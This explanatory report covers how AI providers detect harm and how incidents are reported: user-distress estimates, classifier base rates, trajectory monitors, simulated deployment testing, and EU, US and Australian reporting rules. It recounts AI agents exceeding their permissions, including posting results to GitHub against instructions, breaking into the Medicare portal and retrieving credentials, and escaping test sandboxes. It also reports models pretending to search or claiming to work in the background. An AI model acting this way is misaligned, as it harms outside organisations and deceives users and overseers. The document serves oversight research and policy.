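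However, the whole process now misses 14 or 15 harmful conversations instead of five. It also takes longer, and the user may have acted on the conversation before a person reads it. Every day, strangers also read about 200 harmless conversations, many of them probably quite personal.

The 2% is optimistic if the provider measured it on ordinary conversations. The harmless conversations that reach the second model are those the first one wrongly flagged, such as a novelist's draft of a suicide note, and the second may well flag them too. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, people have to read about 2,100 conversations a day, of which only 4% are harmful.

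The provider can reduce the harm from delay by choosing a response that suits each stage. Showing all 10,094 users a crisis line number does little harm, even if most of them don't need it. The provider should suspend an account or call the emergency services only after a person has judged it necessary.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Base rates also affect estimates of how common a problem is. In October 2025, OpenAI published the following estimates for ChatGPT:

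| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer calculated that, among more than 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to 560,000 people in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

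The estimates count people in distress, regardless of whether the chatbot helped or harmed them. Platformer points out that mental illness was widespread before ChatGPT and that ChatGPT's contribution to it is an open question. OpenAI also estimated that an update reduced undesirable replies by 65 to 80%, but it did not publish the rate before the update, so outsiders can't calculate how many undesirable replies remained.

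OpenAI defined the categories in detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond, and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake.

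Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 of the models' replies and agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. This is modest, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. More importantly, the clinicians were judging whether a reply was desirable, so their agreement is no evidence that OpenAI counted the right users.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot, and the earlier example shows why. The classifier flagged 1.0094% of all conversations. A provider that knows r and f can work back to the true share:

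π = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

With f at exactly 1%, the estimate is 100 harmful conversations in a million. If f is really 0.99%, the estimate is about 206, so an error of a hundredth of a percentage point doubles it. Few providers could measure f that precisely. OpenAI does not report the precision or recall of its own system.

False alarms inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged, because true signs tend to come from the same few people while false alarms are scattered. If everyone sent 50 messages a week and the system wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 0.05% of users each week. If another 0.02% were really in distress and sent 22 or 23 flagged messages each, the totals would match OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Nine-tenths of the flags would then be correct,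 yet most of the flagged users would be well. The published figures don't rule out this possibility, or the opposite one, that the system misses many people and the true share is higher.

An independent check would help, but only OpenAI has the conversations. Futurism repeated Wired's criticism that the company relied on its own benchmarks. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new estimates of how many users are affected.

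The closest comparison is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. According to Anthropic, roughly one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the severe forms. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These figures can't confirm OpenAI's, since they concern a different product and count conversations instead of people. The distortion ratings also measure potential rather than actual distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

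### Random samples read by people

A person who reads conversations chosen at random can notice harm that no classifier covers, and the sample gives a fair estimate of anything common. It is a poor way to find rare harm. If people read 1,000 of the million conversations a day, the chance of seeing at least one of the 100 harmful ones is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

or about one day in ten. To see ten cases, they would have to read about 100,000 conversations, which at five minutes each is more than four years of work for one person.

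The provider can do better by sampling some topics more heavily. Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Suppose 10,000 of the day's conversations concern mental health and contain 90 of the 100 harmful ones. A sample of 1,000 of these would include about nine harmful conversations, and multiplying by ten gives a good estimate for the group. The other ten harmful conversations would still be very hard to find among the remaining 990,000, so the provider should still read some of those.

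Some harm also develops over more than one conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was 82, because a few were extremely long. A reviewer who picks conversations at random will mostly get short ones, and may see nothing wrong in them. Picking users at random and reading all their conversations would show how a delusion developed, but these 19 people's logs averaged more than 20,000 messages each, and few users would want a stranger to read everything they had written.

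### Complaints from users and their families

A complaint can describe what happened after the conversation ended, such as a lost job or a night in hospital, which no classifier can detect. Complaints also cost the provider little to collect. But people complain only about harm they notice and attribute to the product.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew a user, mostly relatives and partners. In 40.5% of the reports, the user had lost insight, meaning they no longer recognised their beliefs as a symptom. Someone in that state has no reason to complain. Four reports mentioned a death by suicide, which only someone else could report. A complaint form that accepts reports only from users would therefore miss many of the worst cases.

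Relatives may never have seen the conversation, and the provider can't simply show it to them. Without it, the provider may be unable to tell what the chatbot contributed. About a third of the reports mentioned previous mental illness. Because people chose whether to respond, the 102 reports that involved delusions can't be used to estimate how common delusions are among users.

Ratings are even less reliable for this kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average, perhaps because the chatbot told people what they wanted to hear. A provider that monitored only satisfaction would count some of its most worrying conversations as successes.

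### Flaw reports from outside researchers

A flaw report describes a weakness that others can reproduce, unlike a complaint, which describes what happened to one person. A useful report gives the product version, the full conversation and the number of attempts. If a researcher writes that the chatbot endorsed a persecution fantasy in 6 of 20 attempts, the provider can repeat the test and later check whether a fix worked. Outsiders also have no launch date to meet, and they try things that employees didn't think of.

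They usually can't tell how often the weakness matters in real use, because they don't see other people's conversations. The 19 logs came from people who had already been harmed, so they show in detail how such cases unfold but not how common they are. The logs also go out of date quickly, since 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model.

Such logs can still be used to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses 589 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. Each model continues the conversations, and another language model judges whether its replies show any of 16 behaviours linked to such spirals. *DelusionEval* then compares the results with the original chatbot's replies. A good result would show that a model handles these known cases better, but the improvement may not extend to spirals that begin differently.

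A policy brief from Stanford recommends that developers give outside auditors access to their models and report on their safety tests. Auditors can use this access to look for flaws, but they would need conversations, or statistics about them, to check an estimate such as OpenAI's.

### Limited releases

A provider can also give the product to a few people first and watch closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal release of a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. But the public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model published them there. Earlier models gave up when they met restrictions on outside access, but this one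 kept trying for an hour.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The small scale made it possible to stop early. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other participants had already used the method in their own entries.

A limited release shows only how its participants use the chatbot, and employees of an AI company are unlikely to resemble a lonely user who talks to it every night. The release may also be too short. Among the 64 reports of mental harm that stated how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months. The harm may have begun much earlier than that, but a two-week trial could easily end before any harm began.

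### Tests built from past conversations

Real conversations can also help a provider predict how a new model will behave before anyone uses it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed details that could identify the users, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. After release, the researchers repeated the measurement on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

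Models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. When asked to judge whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the traditional tests. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation also predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

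The estimates of exact rates in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were less impressive, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They expected these predictions to be more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but overall they were not. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

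The same grader produced both the predictions and the figures used to check them. If it misses a subtle form of flattery, it will miss it both before and after release, so the predictions and the later figures can agree while both are too low. Agreement therefore shows that the researchers can predict what the grader will count, but people still have to check separately whether it counts the right things.

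The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Each test covers a single reply, so it can't show a new model gradually drawing a user into a delusion. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

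Outsiders can apply the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, against 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, the method identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is probably weakest on sensitive subjects, which matter most, because people who volunteered to share their chats may have left those subjects out, as OpenAI acknowledges.

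### When the sequence is the harm

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that are each acceptable alone. Suppose the coding agent in the running example copies the customer table into a temporary folder to test a change. An hour later, it makes the folder public so that a programmer can download a chart. Together these actions publish the customers' records, but a reviewer that sees one command at a time would allow both because each is routine.

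*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. A misunderstanding in the first step can affect every later step. Each action then looks sensible given the previous one, and the error may become apparent only at the end.

An alarm that monitors sequences of actions can check for combinations that create a hazard, such as placing customer data in a folder that is about to become public. It can also check whether the agent's actions are moving further from the user's request, whether it is accessing systems the task doesn't require, or whether it is repeatedly attempting something the user or a safeguard has already refused. OpenAI's new monitor examines the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a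 safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Some alarms need no language model. A program can mark every file that contains customer data and require approval before anyone publishes a folder that includes a marked file. This method is reliable for the hazards the analysts listed. Recognising that an agent has strayed from its task requires more judgement, and a language model used for this can make mistakes.

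False alarms accumulate over long tasks. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt 33% of harmless sessions with 40 actions and 87% of those with 200. Judging the whole sequence of actions together avoids some of these false alarms, but Huo and colleagues note that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Users who are interrupted too often may start to approve everything, including sessions that should be stopped.

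To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no figures, and the test was an easy one because these situations had inspired the monitor. One of the misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. Its severity looks low only if the harm it could have done is ignored.

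### Harm that nobody built a classifier for

A provider can search for new kinds of harm by starting from users' reactions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, check whether the chatbot had done something wrong, and group the results by theme. In one case, the chatbot said it would work in the background and reported progress, although it could not work that way, and the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet command that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells.

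Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models. Looking for worsening mood is useful for discovering types of failure, but it would be a poor filter. If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, more than 90% of violations occur in the other 95%. It also misses harm that users enjoy. Sharma and colleagues instead used Anthropic's Clio to group conversations by what the chatbot did. They found the chatbot confirming stories of persecution and writing complete romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged, though they had decided beforehand to look for threats to users' judgement and autonomy.

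Trends in complaints can also reveal a new problem if the team compares them with the number of users. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models were released at about that time, but the mix of people sending feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. Press coverage can also increase complaints, since people who read about a harm may recognise it in their own past.

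A provider can search its old records for a harm that somebody has newly described. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports one such search. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to check whether Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by 24 July had found three incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

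All three cases occurred during evaluations of the models' hacking skills, not in customer use. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its released products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

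The earliest incidents dated back to April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed them either. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so Anthropic would have needed to read about 55,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Searching for a specific sign took two days, but this was possible only because the transcripts still existed. A company that deleted transcripts after 90 days might have lost the earliest ones.

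Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The tests relied on the test machines making no connections to unapproved outside addresses. Such connections were easy to count, and an alarm on the first one could have gone off in April.

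## Incidents, near misses and duties to report them

A provider that discovers its agents have entered another organisation's systems has to decide whom to tell and how soon. Laws specify this for only some events, and each law has its own definition of what a company must report.

### What the definitions cover

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the widest definition. It defines an "AI incident" as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human and legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm "AI hazards", and these include near misses. Governments can adopt these definitions, but the OECD can't oblige anyone to report.

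The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many of the terms as undefined or vague and reports broad criticism from industry.

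California's SB 53, a law for developers of the largest models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". There are four types:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

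Only the last of these can occur without harm, so the law covers one narrow type of near miss.

Two older American rules take a different approach. A medical device manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have contributed to. It must also report near misses, meaning malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. A crash involving automated driving can be reportable if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the company hasn't established that the automation caused the crash.

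### Who reports, to whom and how fast

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes |
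| California, SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, to the state | 72 hours | No, from the start of 2027 |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 days; 5 working days if the danger calls for urgent action | Yes |
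| US automated driving | Manufacturers and operators, to the road safety agency NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some others | The order dates from 2021, and these are its terms as of June 2025 |

Fischer and Presta (2026) add in *AI Goes Off Script* that an Illinois law will also take effect in 2027 with a 72-hour limit, and that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California.

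The answer in the first row is "No" because the EU's amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The duty to report applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it binds nobody until then. The European Commission published draft guidance on the duty for comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by December 2026, but this matters less while the duty is on hold.

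Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. That phrase is vague, but a voluntary code of practice for these models sets limits in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption to critical infrastructure, both the same as in the high-risk rules, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

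Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of the event, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The EU partly addresses this by requiring a monitoring plan for high-risk systems.

The rules for frontier models also leave out many companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for defining such models by the money and computation needed to train them, and argue that it would be better to consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it runs. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If the company in the running example ran an open model on its own servers, the model's developer would never see what went wrong, and the company would have no duty to report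 it under either state's law. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain.

### A database restored from backup

Suppose the coding agent deletes the table of paying customers at noon and the operations team restores it by six. If nobody outside the company noticed, the OECD would call this a hazard. If the missing data harmed people outside the company, as the PocketOS deletion harmed the rental companies, it would arguably be an incident.

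The EU's high-risk rules would not apply, because the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, does not list maintaining a company's database among the high-risk uses. The separate duty for general-purpose models could apply to the model's provider, but a few hours without some records hardly counts as serious harm to property. In California, this would fall far short of a critical safety incident.

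The medical device rule could give a different answer. If the software counted as a medical device and the deleted data included patients' drug doses, the manufacturer would have to report the deletion even if staff restored every dose before anyone took a tablet, because the same malfunction might kill someone next time if the backup were unreadable. Of the rules in the table, this one is closest to hazard analysis, which also considers the harm a malfunction could cause.

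### A bias that appears only in the totals

Suppose a hiring program invites 30% of qualified men to an interview but only 24% of equally qualified women. No single rejection would reveal this gap. With 100 applicants of each sex, a gap of at least six points in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time, even if the program treated both sexes equally. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the provider needs about 860 applicants of each sex. If 100 of each apply every month, that takes almost nine months.

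The OECD's definition covers this because it includes a series of events and violations of rights. The EU's definition probably covers it too, since hiring is a high-risk use and the definition includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. But the provider's 15 days to report would start only after those nine months, and perhaps later, because a statistical gap isn't automatically illegal and lawyers may need time to decide whether this one is. California's law does not cover discrimination.

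The FDA's rules handle gradual harm somewhat better, at least in their wording. They cover cases where a manufacturer may learn that urgent action is needed from a trend analysis rather than a single event. A supplier whose sepsis program slowly gets worse for young patients could therefore have five working days to report once its own figures show a serious danger.

### Harm from two systems together

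In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz criticised the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. They cite pricing programs in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without any explicit agreement, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes.

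Two filling stations might use pricing programs from different suppliers, each following the other's price upwards for as long as sales hold up. Neither program malfunctions, so a supplier that tests only its own will find nothing wrong, and neither supplier can see the other's records. The OECD's definition of an incident includes harm from "one or more" systems, so the price rise could count as one, although it is debatable whether higher prices are harm to a community.

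The AI Act's scope is a bigger obstacle to reporting than its definition of an incident. The definition refers to "an AI system", but it also says "directly or indirectly", so it could cover a system that contributed only part of the harm. The final guidance could say so without a change in the law. However, setting fuel prices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and guidance can't add it.

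The criticism is stronger where small events add up. Fernández Ashman and her co-authors mention a cyberattack, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. They argue that such an attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft. The code lets a provider combine several similar incidents in one report, according to act legal, but this doesn't help if no single event counts as an incident.

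Crash reporting rules for automated driving avoid the problem. When driverless cars from two companies collide, each company has to report the crash if it meets the threshold, whatever the cause. The regulator then has both accounts and can work out how the cars affected each other. This works because a crash is easy to recognise. An equally simple trigger for rising prices would be harder to write.

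### The Medicare portal

On 24 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent had opened public and non-public files, according to the transcript (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, describes the agent as an experimental model for internal use only, without the full safeguards of the company's public products. During training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and, though nobody had asked it to break into anything, discovered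 a way into the non-public part of the service and looked for the answer there.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
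| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach. A rule requiring notice within 15 days of discovery would have set a deadline of 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour rule would have set one of 15 August. Neither would have shortened those 54 days. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to review earlier training and evaluation runs, of which there were billions. It says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted someone at once.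 The portal's own defences also failed to detect the breach, and the Australian government's investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses, and described the subject as a "security vulnerability". This is a normal channel for a researcher who has noticed a flaw, but a poor way for a company to tell a government that its software has been inside a government server. No one read the email for almost 36 hours.

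Its content also needed correcting. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement says the model retrieved credentials and internal files. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The correction about credentials supports sending updates after an early notice rather than waiting, because Services Australia could have started closing the gap in August. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and the response.

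None of the laws in the earlier table clearly required a report. Fischer and Presta write that no such breakout has yet clearly met the reporting threshold in the American state laws. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. To apply to an event like this one, that legislation would have to cover models that a company is still testing as well as released ones.

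### OpenAI's report to the European Commission

On 7 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DseWiki, a German website that programmers edit together. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color quotes him at length in *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the site to store results and leave hints for later agents, and some tried to exploit its security flaws. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, an average of fewer than five each, so hardly any agent would have stood out on its own.

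According to Bénin Web TV's *l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used wikis in this way but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations. The article also notes that the case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Regnier did not say when the report arrived. Hennis (2026) adds in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission did not name the provision it was filed under. He finds it hard to fit the events into the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents' notes filling a dormant wiki are far from serious harm to property. People call it a serious incident report, but it is unclear whether the law required it.

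OpenAI may have had good reasons to file anyway. The code of practice, which it signed in 2025, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Filing an unnecessary report is also a small burden compared with the fine the Commission can impose, which is up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover.

However, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

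Specialists disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, since it led to none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It evidently expects more than notice that an incident occurred.

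Hennis also distinguishes reporting incidents from keeping track of them. The AI Act never mentions near misses, but the code mentions them three times. For example, a provider that signed the code must reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. To do this, it has to record near misses, even if it never has to report them to anyone. The code also suggests watching public forums for patterns of use, which might have revealed the activity on DseWiki while it was going on.

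### What public databases count

Because companies report so little, researchers and journalists often turn to public databases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents because it depends on public media reports. The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software retrieves news events tagged with terms such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car", and language models then classify them.

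The two methods produce very different totals from the same amount of AI harm in the world. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives older figures of 1,140 incidents for the AI Incident Database and about 330 new reports a month for the OECD's monitor. At that rate, the monitor would add as many entries in three and a half months as the database had collected in total.

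Both databases can include only what becomes news. A fatal crash gets into the papers within hours, but the women the hiring program passed over don't know anything happened to them. The Medicare breach could not have entered any news-based database before late September, three months after it occurred. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users themselves report too few such incidents.

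Even when companies disclose an event, they leave much out. The security firm Manifold examined 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The median for all such events is probably higher, because this figure excludes those not yet disclosed. Only 24% of the cases had a fully explained root cause, and only 12% had the exact model and version disclosed, so another company using the same agent often couldn't tell whether it had the same problem. Manifold sells security for AI and benefits from concern about such incidents, but its figures agree with the other evidence.

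A count of incidents also doesn't show how often AI use leads to one. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reports of AI-related incidents rose 50% in a year, but AI could still have become safer. If people used AI three times as much and each use became half as likely to cause a reported incident, the count would rise by 50%. It would also rise by 50% if nothing changed except that newspapers covered 1.5% of incidents instead of 1%. As with users' reports about coding agents, the figures needed to calculate a rate are missing. The database's editors also keep adding incidents from past years, so comparisons with the latest year are especially unreliable.

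The databases are much better for finding examples of incidents than for estimating how common they are. An analyst who finds three cases of agents using a credential from an unrelated file can add this behavior to her list of scenarios without knowing how often it happens.

Companies' financial reports provide only limited evidence of AI incidents, even though American law penalises false statements to investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the statements were generic or gave few details about how the company was reducing the risk. A warning that AI "may produce errors" protects a company if something goes wrong later, but contains no information about what has already gone wrong. The increase is therefore better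 evidence of what lawyers recommend than of how AI behaves.

### Learning from near misses

The usual argument for reporting near misses comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

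The United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names, publishes what others can learn from, and alerts the authorities to urgent dangers. The regulator promises not to use the reports against the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. Under certain conditions, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty. This gives pilots a personal reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

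The statistical benefit can be large. Suppose 100 companies use the coding agent from the running example. Each month the agent drafts 1,000 destructive commands across all of them, reviewers stop 900, the databases execute 100, and two of these deletions become permanent because restoration fails. Then an update doubles the number of destructive commands. Permanent losses rise from two to four a month, which is weak evidence of a change because four or more would occur by chance in 14% of ordinary months. Executed deletions rise from 100 to 200, which would almost never happen by chance.

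The 900 blocked commands add little to this. Including them would multiply the number of reports by ten, and at ten minutes a report, someone would have to work full-time to read about this one hazard in one product. A better rule would require an individual report when a dangerous action got through and only recovery prevented the loss. For blocked commands, the companies could send monthly totals, along with the number of commands the agent drafted so that the regulator could calculate a rate.

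Even defining a near miss is difficult. OpenAI's review found activity on four Australian government services. On the Medicare portal, the model clearly gained access without permission. At a health agency in Victoria, agents used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was supposed to be accessible. At a national statistics institute, attempts to bypass access controls failed, and the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public. A duty to report every attempt would also cover the activity at the institute. If the duty covered only successful intrusions, it would be unclear whether use of the key had to be reported.

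Liability is harder to deal with because companies worry that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to submit and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. Confidentiality would also help. MITRE, an American non-profit, already runs a site where companies can confidentially share AI incidents such as tampering with models.

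But aviation's protections don't transfer completely to AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides who made the mistake. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and a report about 3,000 agents on a German wiki would identify the company that filed it even with the name removed. Aviation also promises leniency to individuals, while an AI provider is a firm that has to consider its share price. The closest equivalent to the pilot may be an engineer who saw what happened. Fernández Ashman and colleagues complain that the EU's draft guidance gives whistleblowers, users and researchers no structured way to report.

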